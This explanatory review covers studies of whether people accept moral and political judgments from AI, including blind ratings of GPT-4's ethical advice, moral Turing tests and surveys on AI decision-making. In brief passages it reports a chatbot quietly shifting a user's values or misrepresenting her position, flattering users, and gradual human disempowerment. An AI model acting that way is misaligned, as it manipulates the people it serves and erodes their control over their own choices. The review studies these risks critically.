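# Public willingness to let AI systems make moral and political judgments

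## What it means to let an AI make a moral or political judgment

People ask chatbots moral and political questions as well as questions about recipes and tax forms. Chatbots run on large language models, which companies train on very large amounts of text and then tune, partly on people's ratings of the answers. A moral judgment is about what someone ought to do or what people owe each other, and a political judgment is about what a community should do together, including what it should make its members do. Researchers have studied people's willingness to leave such judgments to a machine by asking very different questions. Some have readers grade advice without telling them who wrote it, and others ask citizens whether an AI would govern better than politicians. Either result can be taken as evidence that the public does or does not "trust AI" with morals, although the same person could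 easily favor AI on one question and not the other.

### A wood and three hundred homes

Suppose a town owns a wood on its edge, and a builder offers to clear it and put up 300 homes. Before voting, the council will want to know how many of those homes local families could afford, what would happen to rents, which species would disappear and how many people walk there now. These questions call for factual judgments, which are about what is or will be the case. Experts may get them wrong, but their answers can often be checked later, for example by counting the affordable homes once they are built.

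The council also has to decide whether the homes matter more than the wood, and whether the loss should fall on the people who walk under the trees every day or on the families who will go on paying high rents if the trees stay. These questions call for evaluative judgments, which concern what is good, right, fair or worth more. No later event can settle them the way a count settles the number of homes. People often mix factual and evaluative judgments in ordinary talk (someone who calls the wood "degraded" is both describing it and judging it), and some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate facts from values cleanly. Even so, two councillors who agree on every forecast can vote differently because they disagree about what matters more.

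*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, uses nearly the same case to distinguish three ways an AI could lead a person astray. A resident might come to believe that the land is scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. She might know it is such a forest but come to think, under pressure she does not notice, that economic needs should override protecting it. Or she might keep both her facts and her values straight but, short of time, ask the chatbot to draft a public comment and send in a text that does not express her position. The resident could correct the false belief by visiting the land. The shifted value is much harder to detect, because she can check it only against her own sense of what matters to her, which the conversation has changed.

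Deference is adopting another's judgment because it is theirs, without being persuaded by the reasons for it. A councillor who is convinced by a chatbot's case for keeping the wood has not deferred, just as she would not have if a letter in the local paper had convinced her. She has deferred if she would have accepted the opposite answer from the same source just as easily. Deference to chatbots is hard to observe from outside because they usually give reasons along with a verdict, and a person could be swayed by either.

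Delegation is letting someone or something else make a judgment or decision for you. The councillor who defers adopts another's view about the wood, but one who hands over the decision altogether may never form a view. People can also delegate to different degrees. Sharma and colleagues grade conversations by how far users hand over their value judgments. At the bottom of the scale, the AI helps a user clarify her own values. Further up, she treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong, for example by asking it whether she is a good person, and at the top she trusts nobody else's ethical guidance. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to cede authority to one another. They argue that the harm depends on whether the person ends up with false beliefs, adopts values that are not her own, or acts against her values.

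Binding authority is the power to make decisions that others must follow whether or not they agree. No amount of private deference creates it. Even if a resident defers to a chatbot on everything, her neighbour remains free to ignore it. For the chatbot's answer to bind the neighbour, an institution has to back it, through a court ruling, a contract or a council vote, and enforce it against people who think it is wrong.

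### Five degrees of involvement

An AI could enter the dispute over the wood at any of five points, and they differ in what people hand over.

1. The local paper prints two unsigned essays on the wood, and most readers prefer the one that a chatbot wrote. They admire a text. Nobody has asked a machine for advice and nobody has to do anything.
2. A councillor asks a chatbot what the town should do, knowing that it is a chatbot, and sets the answer beside what her neighbours and the planning officer have told her.
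3. She follows the advice. She had leaned towards the homes, the chatbot recommended keeping the wood, and she votes to keep it.
4. The builder and a residents' group end up in a legal dispute and submit it to an AI arbitrator. The ruling binds both of them, including the one that loses.
5. The national government lets an AI system write the planning rules, which decide what may happen to every wood in the country and apply to people who have never heard of this one.

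All five degrees involve evaluative judgment. They differ in who has to live with the result and whether those people can still reject it. At the first three, a human can reject the AI's answer with no more effort than thinking again. At the fourth, the parties have agreed to give up that option for one case. At the fifth, the answer binds people who never agreed to this.

### What a study can measure

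The evidence on all this comes from four kinds of measurement, and none of them reaches every degree.

In a blind rating, people judge a piece of advice without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Because this removes prejudice for or against machines, it is the right way to find out whether the text itself seems wise, fair or well argued. For the same reason, it cannot show whether people would accept that text from a machine, so it measures only the first degree.

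Other studies disclose the source. In the neatest version, everyone reads identical advice and only the label naming its source changes, so any difference in the ratings must come from what people think of the adviser. This is much closer to the position of the councillor at her keyboard. But raters don't have to act on the advice, so they can rate it highly even if they would never take it.

Behaviour with real stakes is harder to fake. Researchers may let people bet their bonus pay on one adviser or another, or watch whether they change an answer that earns them money. A common yardstick is "weight on advice", which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, define as follows:

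weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a resident guesses that the site would hold 200 homes, hears an estimate of 300 and revises her guess to 230, she has given the advice a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means that she ignored it and 1 that she adopted it outright. People typically give human advice a weight of between 0.30 and 0.35, which is too low, because someone who wants to be accurate should generally move about halfway towards the estimate of a single randomly chosen adviser. This method is a problem for studying moral advice because it depends on there being a right answer. An experimenter can pay people for getting the number of homes right but not for being right about whether homes matter more than a wood, so she has to put something else at stake, such as money that participants really give up or keep.

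Surveys ask people what they would trust, accept or support. They can reach large samples and can cover the fifth degree, which experiments cannot, because no researcher can put a machine in charge of a country's planning law to test whether the public accepts it. However, most respondents have never lived under the arrangement they are asked about. Many surveys also measure comparative trust, meaning trust in AI relative to trust in someone else. A resident who says she would sooner trust a chatbot than her councillors may think well of the chatbot or may just think very badly of the councillors.

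### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists had studied forecasts and estimates for years before anyone ran these studies on moral questions, and two findings from that work set most people's expectations.

Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgment to a machine's even when the machine's is as good or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants in all. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked for airline passengers, and chose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or a human (in most of the studies, themselves). The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, and in the airline task the humans' errors were nearly twice as large. Yet participants who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it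 make errors, chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of those who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the human make larger errors did not put participants off the human to a comparable degree.

Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion, is a preference for advice from algorithms over advice from people. Logg and colleagues had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. In a later experiment, 88% chose to have their bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% chose the algorithm's estimate over their own. National security professionals were an exception, and discounted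 advice from every source. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of one of the experiments, and on average they wrongly expected aversion.

The two results conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen the model's results either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem willing to rely on a machine at first but quick to stop once it errs. Later reviews also found mixed attitudes. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on consumers. They found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and argue that it varies with the setting and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. A second meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies. According to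 MIT Sloan, it found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal tailoring, as with predicting a product's sales.

Much of this may not apply to the wood, because every task in the 2015 and 2019 experiments called for a factual judgment, including the ones that look like matters of taste. Logg's participants, for example, predicted how attractive a woman called Julia would find a man in a photograph. That is a forecast of someone else's evaluation. Similarly, a person can forecast how many residents want to keep the trees without taking a view on whether the trees should stay. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) is a little more relevant. It reports that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that trust rises when researchers make the same task seem more objective.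 This suggests that people would be more reluctant to rely on an AI to judge the worth of the wood than to estimate the number of homes.

But the mechanism that Dietvorst and colleagues found suggests the opposite. Their participants turned against the model after seeing its forecasts next to the true figures, and nobody publishes the true worth of a wood. A chatbot that gives bad moral advice may therefore never make the kind of visible error that drives users away from a forecasting model. The statistical models also gave only a number, whereas a chatbot gives reasons. The older work thus supports two reasonable but conflicting guesses about moral advice.

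### From one degree to the next

The older work does show that a result at one degree can easily fail to hold at the next. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most participants who said they were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. These participants had money at stake, and the question had a right answer. If people's choices differ from their stated confidence even under those conditions, a councillor's high opinion of a chatbot's advice is weak evidence of how she will vote. The inference one degree earlier is no safer, because a reader who preferred the unsigned essay may think less of it, or more, after learning who wrote it.

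Following an AI's advice differs from accepting its binding ruling because people remain free to change the advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in later forecasting experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Similarly, the councillor may be comfortable following the chatbot nine times out of ten because she can overrule it on the tenth.

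The builder and the residents also chose their arbitrator, for one dispute whose stakes they could see, while a person bound by national planning rules may have had no choice at all. Someone could therefore welcome an AI arbitrator and oppose an AI legislature without contradicting herself.

People may reject one of the five degrees and still accept a higher one. The builder and the residents might each refuse the machine's advice but accept its ruling, because each suspects every available human judge of favouring the other side. A voter might strongly dislike chatbot prose and still want an AI in the planning ministry because they think it would not take bribes. Weak results at a lower degree therefore do not rule out strong results at a higher one, so each degree needs its own evidence.

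The higher degrees also raise the worry about disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to shape their own lives or their society according to their own values. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme in which humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. They think societies could reach this condition step by step without any AI seizing power. The question is whether letting a machine decide what a town's wood is worth differs in kind from letting it count the bats, or only in degree.

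## Ratings of AI moral advice when the author is hidden

When readers do not know who wrote a piece of moral advice, they tend to rate a chatbot's at least as highly as a human's. The main evidence comes from three studies published between 2023 and 2025. Each tested GPT models, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, but the humans they were compared with varied: a philosopher who writes a newspaper column, students in an introductory philosophy course, and members of the public. The meaning of the ratings depends a good deal on who the models were compared with.

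### A philosopher's column against GPT-4

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a New York Times column. For *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) took 20 dilemmas from the columns of May to August 2023 and had GPT-4 answer each once. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included Appiah's replies to these dilemmas. The researchers gave GPT-4 one sample of his writing to imitate and adjusted their instructions until its answers resembled his in layout and length (an average of 323 words, compared with his 343).

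In one letter, a man asked whether to tell his spouse about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse, a hard-working doctor, has believed for 15 years that he earns his living as a consultant. GPT-4 replied that by keeping the secret he had denied his spouse an informed choice about how hard to work, and encouraged him to prepare for the conversation.

Three groups judged the answers: 100 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to fill in surveys; MBA students at the Wharton School, where both authors work; and a panel of four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics. Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers to a dilemma and picked the more useful one. The researchers did not tell any of the raters who or what had written the answers.

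| Raters | Mean score, Appiah | Mean score, GPT-4 | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Clergy and academics | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) later re-analysed these data and put GPT-4 ahead by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). If Appiah had any advantage, it was probably no more than about a quarter of a point. In the direct choices, participants chose GPT-4 57% of the time overall, but only the Prolific participants' preference was statistically significant on its own.

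The expert panel in the bottom row is much too small to show that experts endorse GPT-4's advice. The confidence interval for the experts' choices runs from odds of about two to one in favour of Appiah to three to one in favour of GPT-4, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for either. The authors also recruited the panel mainly through their own contacts.

The 2026 paper includes a new experiment with a larger lay sample. In the blind condition, 212 participants chose GPT-4's answer 54% of the time, and the usefulness scores again did not differ significantly. Another group, which knew who wrote each answer, chose GPT-4's 47% of the time. Lay readers seem to have a real but slight preference for GPT-4 over Appiah.

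### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted this in 2000 into a moral Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a human's. Because a machine could fail this test by answering better than people do, they also proposed a comparative version. Judges say whose answers are morally better, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

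In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran simplified forms of both. Their 286 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers used the best answers from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course as the human passages and GPT-4's first responses as the AI passages.

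Participants compared the passages in each pair on ten qualities and could also say that they had no preference. GPT-4's lead on a quality is the number of pairs, out of ten, in which a participant favoured it minus the number in which they favoured the student. The average lead was 3.0 for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality, 2.1 for how much participants agreed with the passage, 1.5 for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue. GPT-4 and the student tied on compassion. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect (r = 0.64) because participants favoured GPT-4 quite consistently, but the margins were small. On virtue, for example, the average participant favoured GPT-4 in about one more pair than the student.

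By this point, only seven participants had guessed that a machine wrote any of the passages. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Eighty percent of participants got more than half of the pairs right, and accuracy on individual pairs ranged from 58% to 82%. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that participants recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality, although participants most often mentioned word choice and length.

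### Perceived moral expertise

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT models with ordinary people and with Appiah in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In the first study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those by other participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist". GPT-4o's advice scored higher than Appiah's for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The Decoder describes the results in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

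This result is stronger than the tie at Wharton, perhaps because GPT-4o was a better adviser than GPT-4. But Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped at least partly with the period of the columns, so it may have learned from Appiah's published answers to some of the test questions.

Perceived moral expertise, the quality named in the study's title, is the degree to which readers find an adviser's moral advice correct, thoughtful and trustworthy. An adviser can be rated highly and still be wrong. Logg and colleagues could check a weight estimate against the true weight, but researchers have no such figure for whether the man with the trust fund should confess. They have only the ratings, and averaging over many raters cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. If most people in a country think it right to beat disobedient children, they will give an adviser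 who condemns it a low rating for moral correctness, and recruiting another 900 of them will not correct that mistake.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He argues that Appiah thinks long and hard about his answers, which may make them harder to accept for a crowd worker who reads them quickly. Terwiesch and Meincke had defended their Prolific raters as conscientious because those who chose between two answers spent a median of 29 minutes on the survey. But the survey covered ten dilemmas, so the median rater spent under three minutes on a letter and two answers of more than 300 words each, about as long as it takes to read them.

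The chatbots' advice may still have been good. GPT-4 could be right about the trust fund and Appiah wrong, but we can't determine that from the ratings.

### Length, polish and other explanations

If the ratings do not measure moral correctness, they may reflect another feature of the texts, such as length. GPT-4's passages in the moral Turing test were longer than the students' (405 characters on average, against 324), which may have helped GPT-4's ratings. But length cannot explain why Prolific participants preferred GPT-4 to Appiah, whose answers were slightly longer on average.

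Polished writing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. An example from Aharoni and colleagues lends this some support. Both passages about the gunpoint robbery condemn it, so readers who preferred one must have done so for something other than its verdict. The student wrote that the robber took a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's phrase is more polished, but it also gives a reason why the robbery was wrong, and a reader could prefer it on either ground. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage but not all of it.

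Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two older models of the GPT-3.5 family. New participants said whether they agreed with each answer and guessed who wrote it. They agreed more with the humans on questions with no moral stakes, and more with the AI on "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Both differences were about half a standard deviation. To make the AI's writing less polished, the researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten one model's answers and add typing errors. They found no AI advantage on the personal dilemmas among 77 further participants.

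This result does not quite prove that polished writing gave the AI answers their advantage. The roughened answers came from a model that had shown no significant advantage on personal dilemmas even before the change; the advantage had come mainly from the other model. Length and typing errors also affected participants' guesses about who wrote an answer, but neither predicted whether participants agreed with it.

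Hiding the author's name does not make a rating fully blind, because readers can still form a view about who wrote the answer. Participants in Garcia's experiment knew that a machine had written some of the answers, and they agreed less with those they thought it had written, whether or not they were right. Suspecting a machine may have lowered their agreement, or they may have attributed answers they already disliked to the machine. At Wharton, some students and experts also wrote to the researchers that they suspected AI authorship.

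Another possibility is that chatbots please readers by avoiding offence. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that tuning on human feedback probably makes GPT-4 more agreeable and less controversial. Comparing average ratings favours such answers. An adviser rated 7 out of 7 by half the readers and 1 by the other half averages 4, which is lower than the average for an adviser everyone rates 5, though some people would get far more from the first. Yet readers don't always prefer caution. Meincke and colleagues found four dilemmas, including one about moving other people's unattended things on a beach, where participants who had read both answers with the authors' names chose the AI less often than others had chosen it before seeing any advice. On those questions, Appiah had said clearly what to do and GPT-4 had been more abstract.

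Sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it advises, is a narrower criticism. GPT-4 did tell the man with the trust fund that it applauded his leaning towards honesty, but the raters had not written the letters. Although the researchers asked them to imagine themselves in his place, nobody had flattered them or endorsed anything they had done. An answer could sway them directly by matching their own moral opinions. Aharoni's participants agreed more with GPT-4's passages than with the students', and the lead on agreement was larger than the lead on virtue or trustworthiness. They may have trusted the author because they already shared its view. A chatbot has much more opportunity to flatter in a private conversation, where it knows what the user has done and hopes to hear, than it had in any of these experiments.

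The choice of comparison text also limits what the studies can show. Outperforming the best answers from students in a first philosophy course is a modest achievement. Appiah's advice is a much stronger comparison, but he writes for readers of a newspaper column, and only about 10% of the Prolific participants read it regularly. None of the studies compared AI advice with advice from a friend who knew the letter-writer or a priest who could ask him questions.

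### Older models, American readers

OpenAI has since superseded all the models in these studies. Even the two papers from 2026 tested texts from GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 family. Newer models' moral advice can differ in content as well as quality. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more favorable to sacrificing one person to save several. Garcia's participants tended to disagree with justifications that mentioned lives saved and deaths avoided. People could therefore approve less of a more capable model's advice on such questions.

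Even a single model version may not give stable answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could shift when the researchers changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Terwiesch and Meincke had raters judge one answer per dilemma, as did Aharoni and colleagues, so their results apply to those particular texts. A user who words the question differently may get another verdict.

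The readers in the Aharoni and Dillion studies were all US adults, and all the texts were in English. Scientific American notes that Dillion and colleagues cite evidence that language models match the moral views of non-Western populations less closely. If raters favour advice that fits their own opinions, a model that learned mostly from Western writing has an advantage with American raters. The scores are a poor guide to how readers in Lagos or Jakarta would rate the same advice.

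### Recognising good advice

Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, an essay by a psychology researcher, objects to relying on such ratings because people do not always recognise good advice and are more likely to follow advisers who seem expert. Those advisers may not be experts, and even real experts can give bad advice. In one series of experiments, people learning a word-search game did no better with advice from its top scorers than with advice from low scorers. In another study, students about to go on a speed date wrongly expected a factual profile of their partner to predict the date better than another student's account of the experience.

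Terwiesch and Meincke can answer part of this objection. They showed the advice to clergy and academics as well as the public, and the panel rated it 4.9 out of 7 on average, whoever had written it. The objection also applies to human advisers, since a reader who cannot recognise good advice from GPT-4 cannot recognise it from Appiah either. The essay accepts this and recommends caution with any single piece of moral advice, human or AI. But this answer concedes the objection's main point, that high ratings are weak evidence of good advice from anyone.

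The second objection is that people want more from an adviser than words. Someone who asks a friend whether to reveal another friend's affair is also confiding in her, and often wants closeness more than instruction. Terwiesch and Meincke can defend their study against this objection, though not a broader claim, because Appiah has no relationship with his correspondents and the comparison with GPT-4 was fair in that respect. They also say plainly that advice in a column differs from advice in life. They see AI as useful mainly where people would not consult an ethicist at all, and suggest that some may find it easier to raise certain subjects with an anonymous machine. GPT-4's tie with Appiah is therefore no evidence that a chatbot could replace a friend.

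### From a high rating to deference

A rater who does not know who wrote a piece of advice cannot be deferring to an AI, even if she admires the advice.

The blind studies show that the text of a chatbot's moral advice need not put people off. Readers did not find it shallow or strange, at least in these samples and for these dilemmas. So if people reject moral advice from a machine, poor writing or obviously bad reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the natural next step is to examine how they view the adviser.

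The ratings don't show whether the same readers would ask a chatbot for moral advice, follow that advice when it meant giving something up, or follow it when the chatbot's reasons didn't convince them. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people who find an AI more virtuous and trustworthy might accept its guidance uncritically. Their experiment didn't test this, since participants compared two passages side by side on ten qualities, which is close to the opposite of uncritical acceptance.

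The same survey asked how willing participants were to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice. By then they knew a machine had written half of what they had read, and most could tell fairly well which half. Their average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), below the midpoint of 3 ("somewhat").

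## Trust in a moral adviser known to be a machine

Aharoni and colleagues asked about chatbots as moral advisers only late in their survey. Other researchers tell people from the start that the adviser or decision-maker is a machine, and usually find that people prefer a human. How strongly people prefer a human depends on whether the machine decides or only advises, and on how much harm a mistake could do.

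### Machines that decide

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray concluded from nine studies that people do not want machines to make such decisions, at least when lives or liberty are at stake. In each of the four studies below, about 240 North Americans read that either a human or a machine would make a decision, then rated how permissible this was on a scale from 1 to 5.

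| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The driving gap is 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Some of it may be a preference for the familiar, since humans normally make the decisions in a car. Participants did not much like the humans deciding in the last two cases either, rating both the doctor and the colonel below the midpoint of 3.

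People seem to object to a machine deciding at all, apart from any expectation that it will decide badly. In the surgery study, the doctor and the computer made the same decision, with the same result. Bigman and Gray also gave some of the stories a good ending, such as a missile strike that succeeded without killing civilians, and participants still preferred a human to decide.

These scenarios are poor evidence of how people see a machine adviser, because in all of them the machine makes the decision. In a later study, Bigman and Gray limited the machine to advising a human who would make the final decision, and the aversion shrank. The councillor's case is closer to this study, since she asks a chatbot about the wood and then votes as she likes. The scenarios also combine factual and evaluative judgments. Whoever decides about the surgery needs to know that it has a 5% chance of killing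 the child, and also has to judge whether that risk is worth taking to save him from paralysis.

### Identical advice under two labels

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) examines advisers rather than decision-makers. In the first study, 1,008 UK residents read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. An adviser then either recommended the sacrifice, because it would have better consequences overall, or rejected it, because killing people is just wrong. Half the participants read that their advisers were human experts and half that they were AI systems, but the advice was the same.

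Participants trusted the AI less and were less willing to trust it on other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following its advice.

However, participants trusted advisers more when they agreed with them, and this agreement accounted for far more of the variation in trust than whether the adviser was labelled human or AI. Going by the study's test statistics, it accounted for about four times as much in dilemmas where the death is a side effect of saving others, and over twenty times as much where the death is the means of saving them. The human advisers were experts with "extensive training", so the AI might have done better in a comparison with people who lacked that training.

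### Reasons for the distrust

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to people's belief that moral decisions require a mind and that machines lack one. They asked participants in the parole study to rate how much the committee and the computer could think and plan, and how much they could feel things such as pain, guilt and compassion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the computer scored 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the aversion in the parole study. In the surgery and drone studies, no significant aversion remained once the analysis controlled for such ratings.

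This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants who already objected to the machine may have rated its mind lower for that reason. A better test is to change how much mind people see in the machine and check whether the aversion changes too. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more able to feel, the aversion did not shrink. Making it seem more expert reduced the aversion, but only when they made its advantage in expertise especially plain. Their experiments therefore give little support to the idea that people would accept a machine's moral decisions if it had feelings.

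People may distrust a machine's moral advice because they expect the machine to reason in the wrong way. Myers and Everett found that participants expected AI advisers to be utilitarian, judging acts by their total consequences, and tended to distrust utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI. In the first study, this distrust remained after they controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Everett concludes in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends on the AI's accuracy and on whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses.

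But participants also trusted the AI less when it gave the non-utilitarian advice that killing is just wrong, so if its reasoning put them off, it must have been the reasoning they expected from it in future. Myers and Everett have some evidence for this. Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree again on a different moral problem, while those who agreed with an AI were less inclined to. They seem to have treated good advice from an AI as more of a fluke. The result is only modestly significant (p = 0.031), so it needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

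Accountability is a third possible explanation. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults to judge a random selection from 100 uses and treatments of AI. Participants rated how acceptable each was from 1 to 7 and ticked whether it was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability. Organisations' uses of AI were less acceptable when more people thought they reduced accountability, even after the researchers allowed for the other four qualities. For personal uses, accountability made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people mainly worry about having nobody to answer for decisions that others impose on them.

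Accountability can be a concern even in personal uses of AI. Participants most often said that accountability suffers (81%) when people cite AI advice to justify their own decisions, for example by telling a partner "my AI recommended it" during a breakup. They rated the acceptability of this use at only 2.08 on average. This is consistent with Myers and Everett's finding that participants blamed someone more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's.

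A machine also has no stake in the outcome. None of these studies tests whether people trust its moral advice less because it can't lose a friend or a career over bad advice, as a human can. The closest evidence suggests that having no stake works in its favor. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) studied moral compliance, which means upholding moral rules that someone else has set. Participants read about a company that had either an AI or a human executive check its ethical conduct, and whose executives had money to gain from lax checks. In one experiment, about a bank, participants rated the company 5.24 out of 7 when the AI did the checking and 4.21 when the executive did. They also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02, against 4.36).

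The team's planned test did not support this explanation. They told some of another 601 participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. If the AI's advantage came from its apparently clean motives, this news should have removed it. Purchase intentions fell sharply for both, but the AI kept its lead of about 0.3 points. Participants still suspected the executive more, which Nyilasy and colleagues attribute to a deep-seated belief about human self-interest. They may be right, but the AI's lead could have another cause, since it persisted after participants learned of the AI's bad motives.

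### Where people draw the line

The compliance experiments raise the question of whether ordinary people separate factual judgments from evaluative ones. In Nyilasy's fifth study, 302 US residents read about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Half read that the company had already adopted detailed standards and needed someone to make sure it followed them. The other half read that it had no standards yet and needed someone to set them. Participants used a slider to rate whether a human or an AI in the role would lead to more ethical outcomes, from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring the AI).

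The average was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making the moral decision. When asked to explain their answers, 35% of the compliance group mentioned an AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the decision group. In the decision group, 52% said that moral matters need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex, compared with 33% of the compliance group.

Checking whether a supplier breaks a clear rule against forced labour is mostly a factual judgment, while choosing the rule is an evaluative one. The 12-point drop is therefore fairly direct evidence that people distinguish between the two. Still, 46.9 is below the midpoint of 50, so participants leaned slightly towards the human even for compliance. They also disagreed widely, with standard deviations of 38 and 35 points on a 100-point scale, so plenty of them would presumably have let the AI write the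 rules.

Castelo and colleagues' work on subjective tasks suggests the same. But it also suggests that wording can change which judgments the public will accept from a machine, if making a task seem more objective raises trust for moral questions too. A planning office that announced a computed "land-use score" for the wood might meet less resistance than one that admitted a machine was weighing trees against homes, although the machine would do the same thing in both cases.

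The line between factual and evaluative items is harder to find in Eriksson's ratings. The researchers did not sort their 100 items this way, but a rough sorting is possible.

| Use of AI | Main kind of judgment | Acceptability (1–7) | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | Evaluative | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Deciding whom you should vote for | Evaluative | 2.11 | 67% | 63% |
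| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | Evaluative | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Drafting new political policies | Evaluative | 2.62 | 69% | 65% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | Evaluative | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Helping to resolve personal conflicts | Evaluative | 3.79 | 34% | 45% |
| Performing surgery without a doctor present | Technical | 1.90 | 96% | 49% |
| Flying passenger planes without pilots | Technical | 1.94 | 93% | 51% |
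| Managing personal finances | Technical | 4.25 | 79% | 38% |
| Drug discovery | Technical | 4.89 | 42% | 29% |

Only about 70 people rated each use, so small gaps mean little. But participants did not give their lowest ratings only to value judgments. They disliked pilotless planes about as much as automated sentencing, though the question for a plane is mostly whether the machine can fly it safely. In both cases, the machine acts without a human, and a mistake could take away years of someone's life or end it. An AI that helps with a personal conflict also deals with values, but it scored nearly two points higher than one that sets sentences.

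Perceived risk does not fully explain the ratings either. About as many people called managing personal finances risky as called deciding asylum cases risky, yet relying on AI for finances scored 1.8 points higher. One plausible reason is that people who hand over their own money bear any loss themselves. Voting is the case most likely to show a specific objection to handing over evaluative judgment, because a single ballot puts no one's life at risk and the voter can still ignore the AI's advice. People still rated relying on AI to decide how to vote at 2.11, slightly lower than letting it judge small claims.

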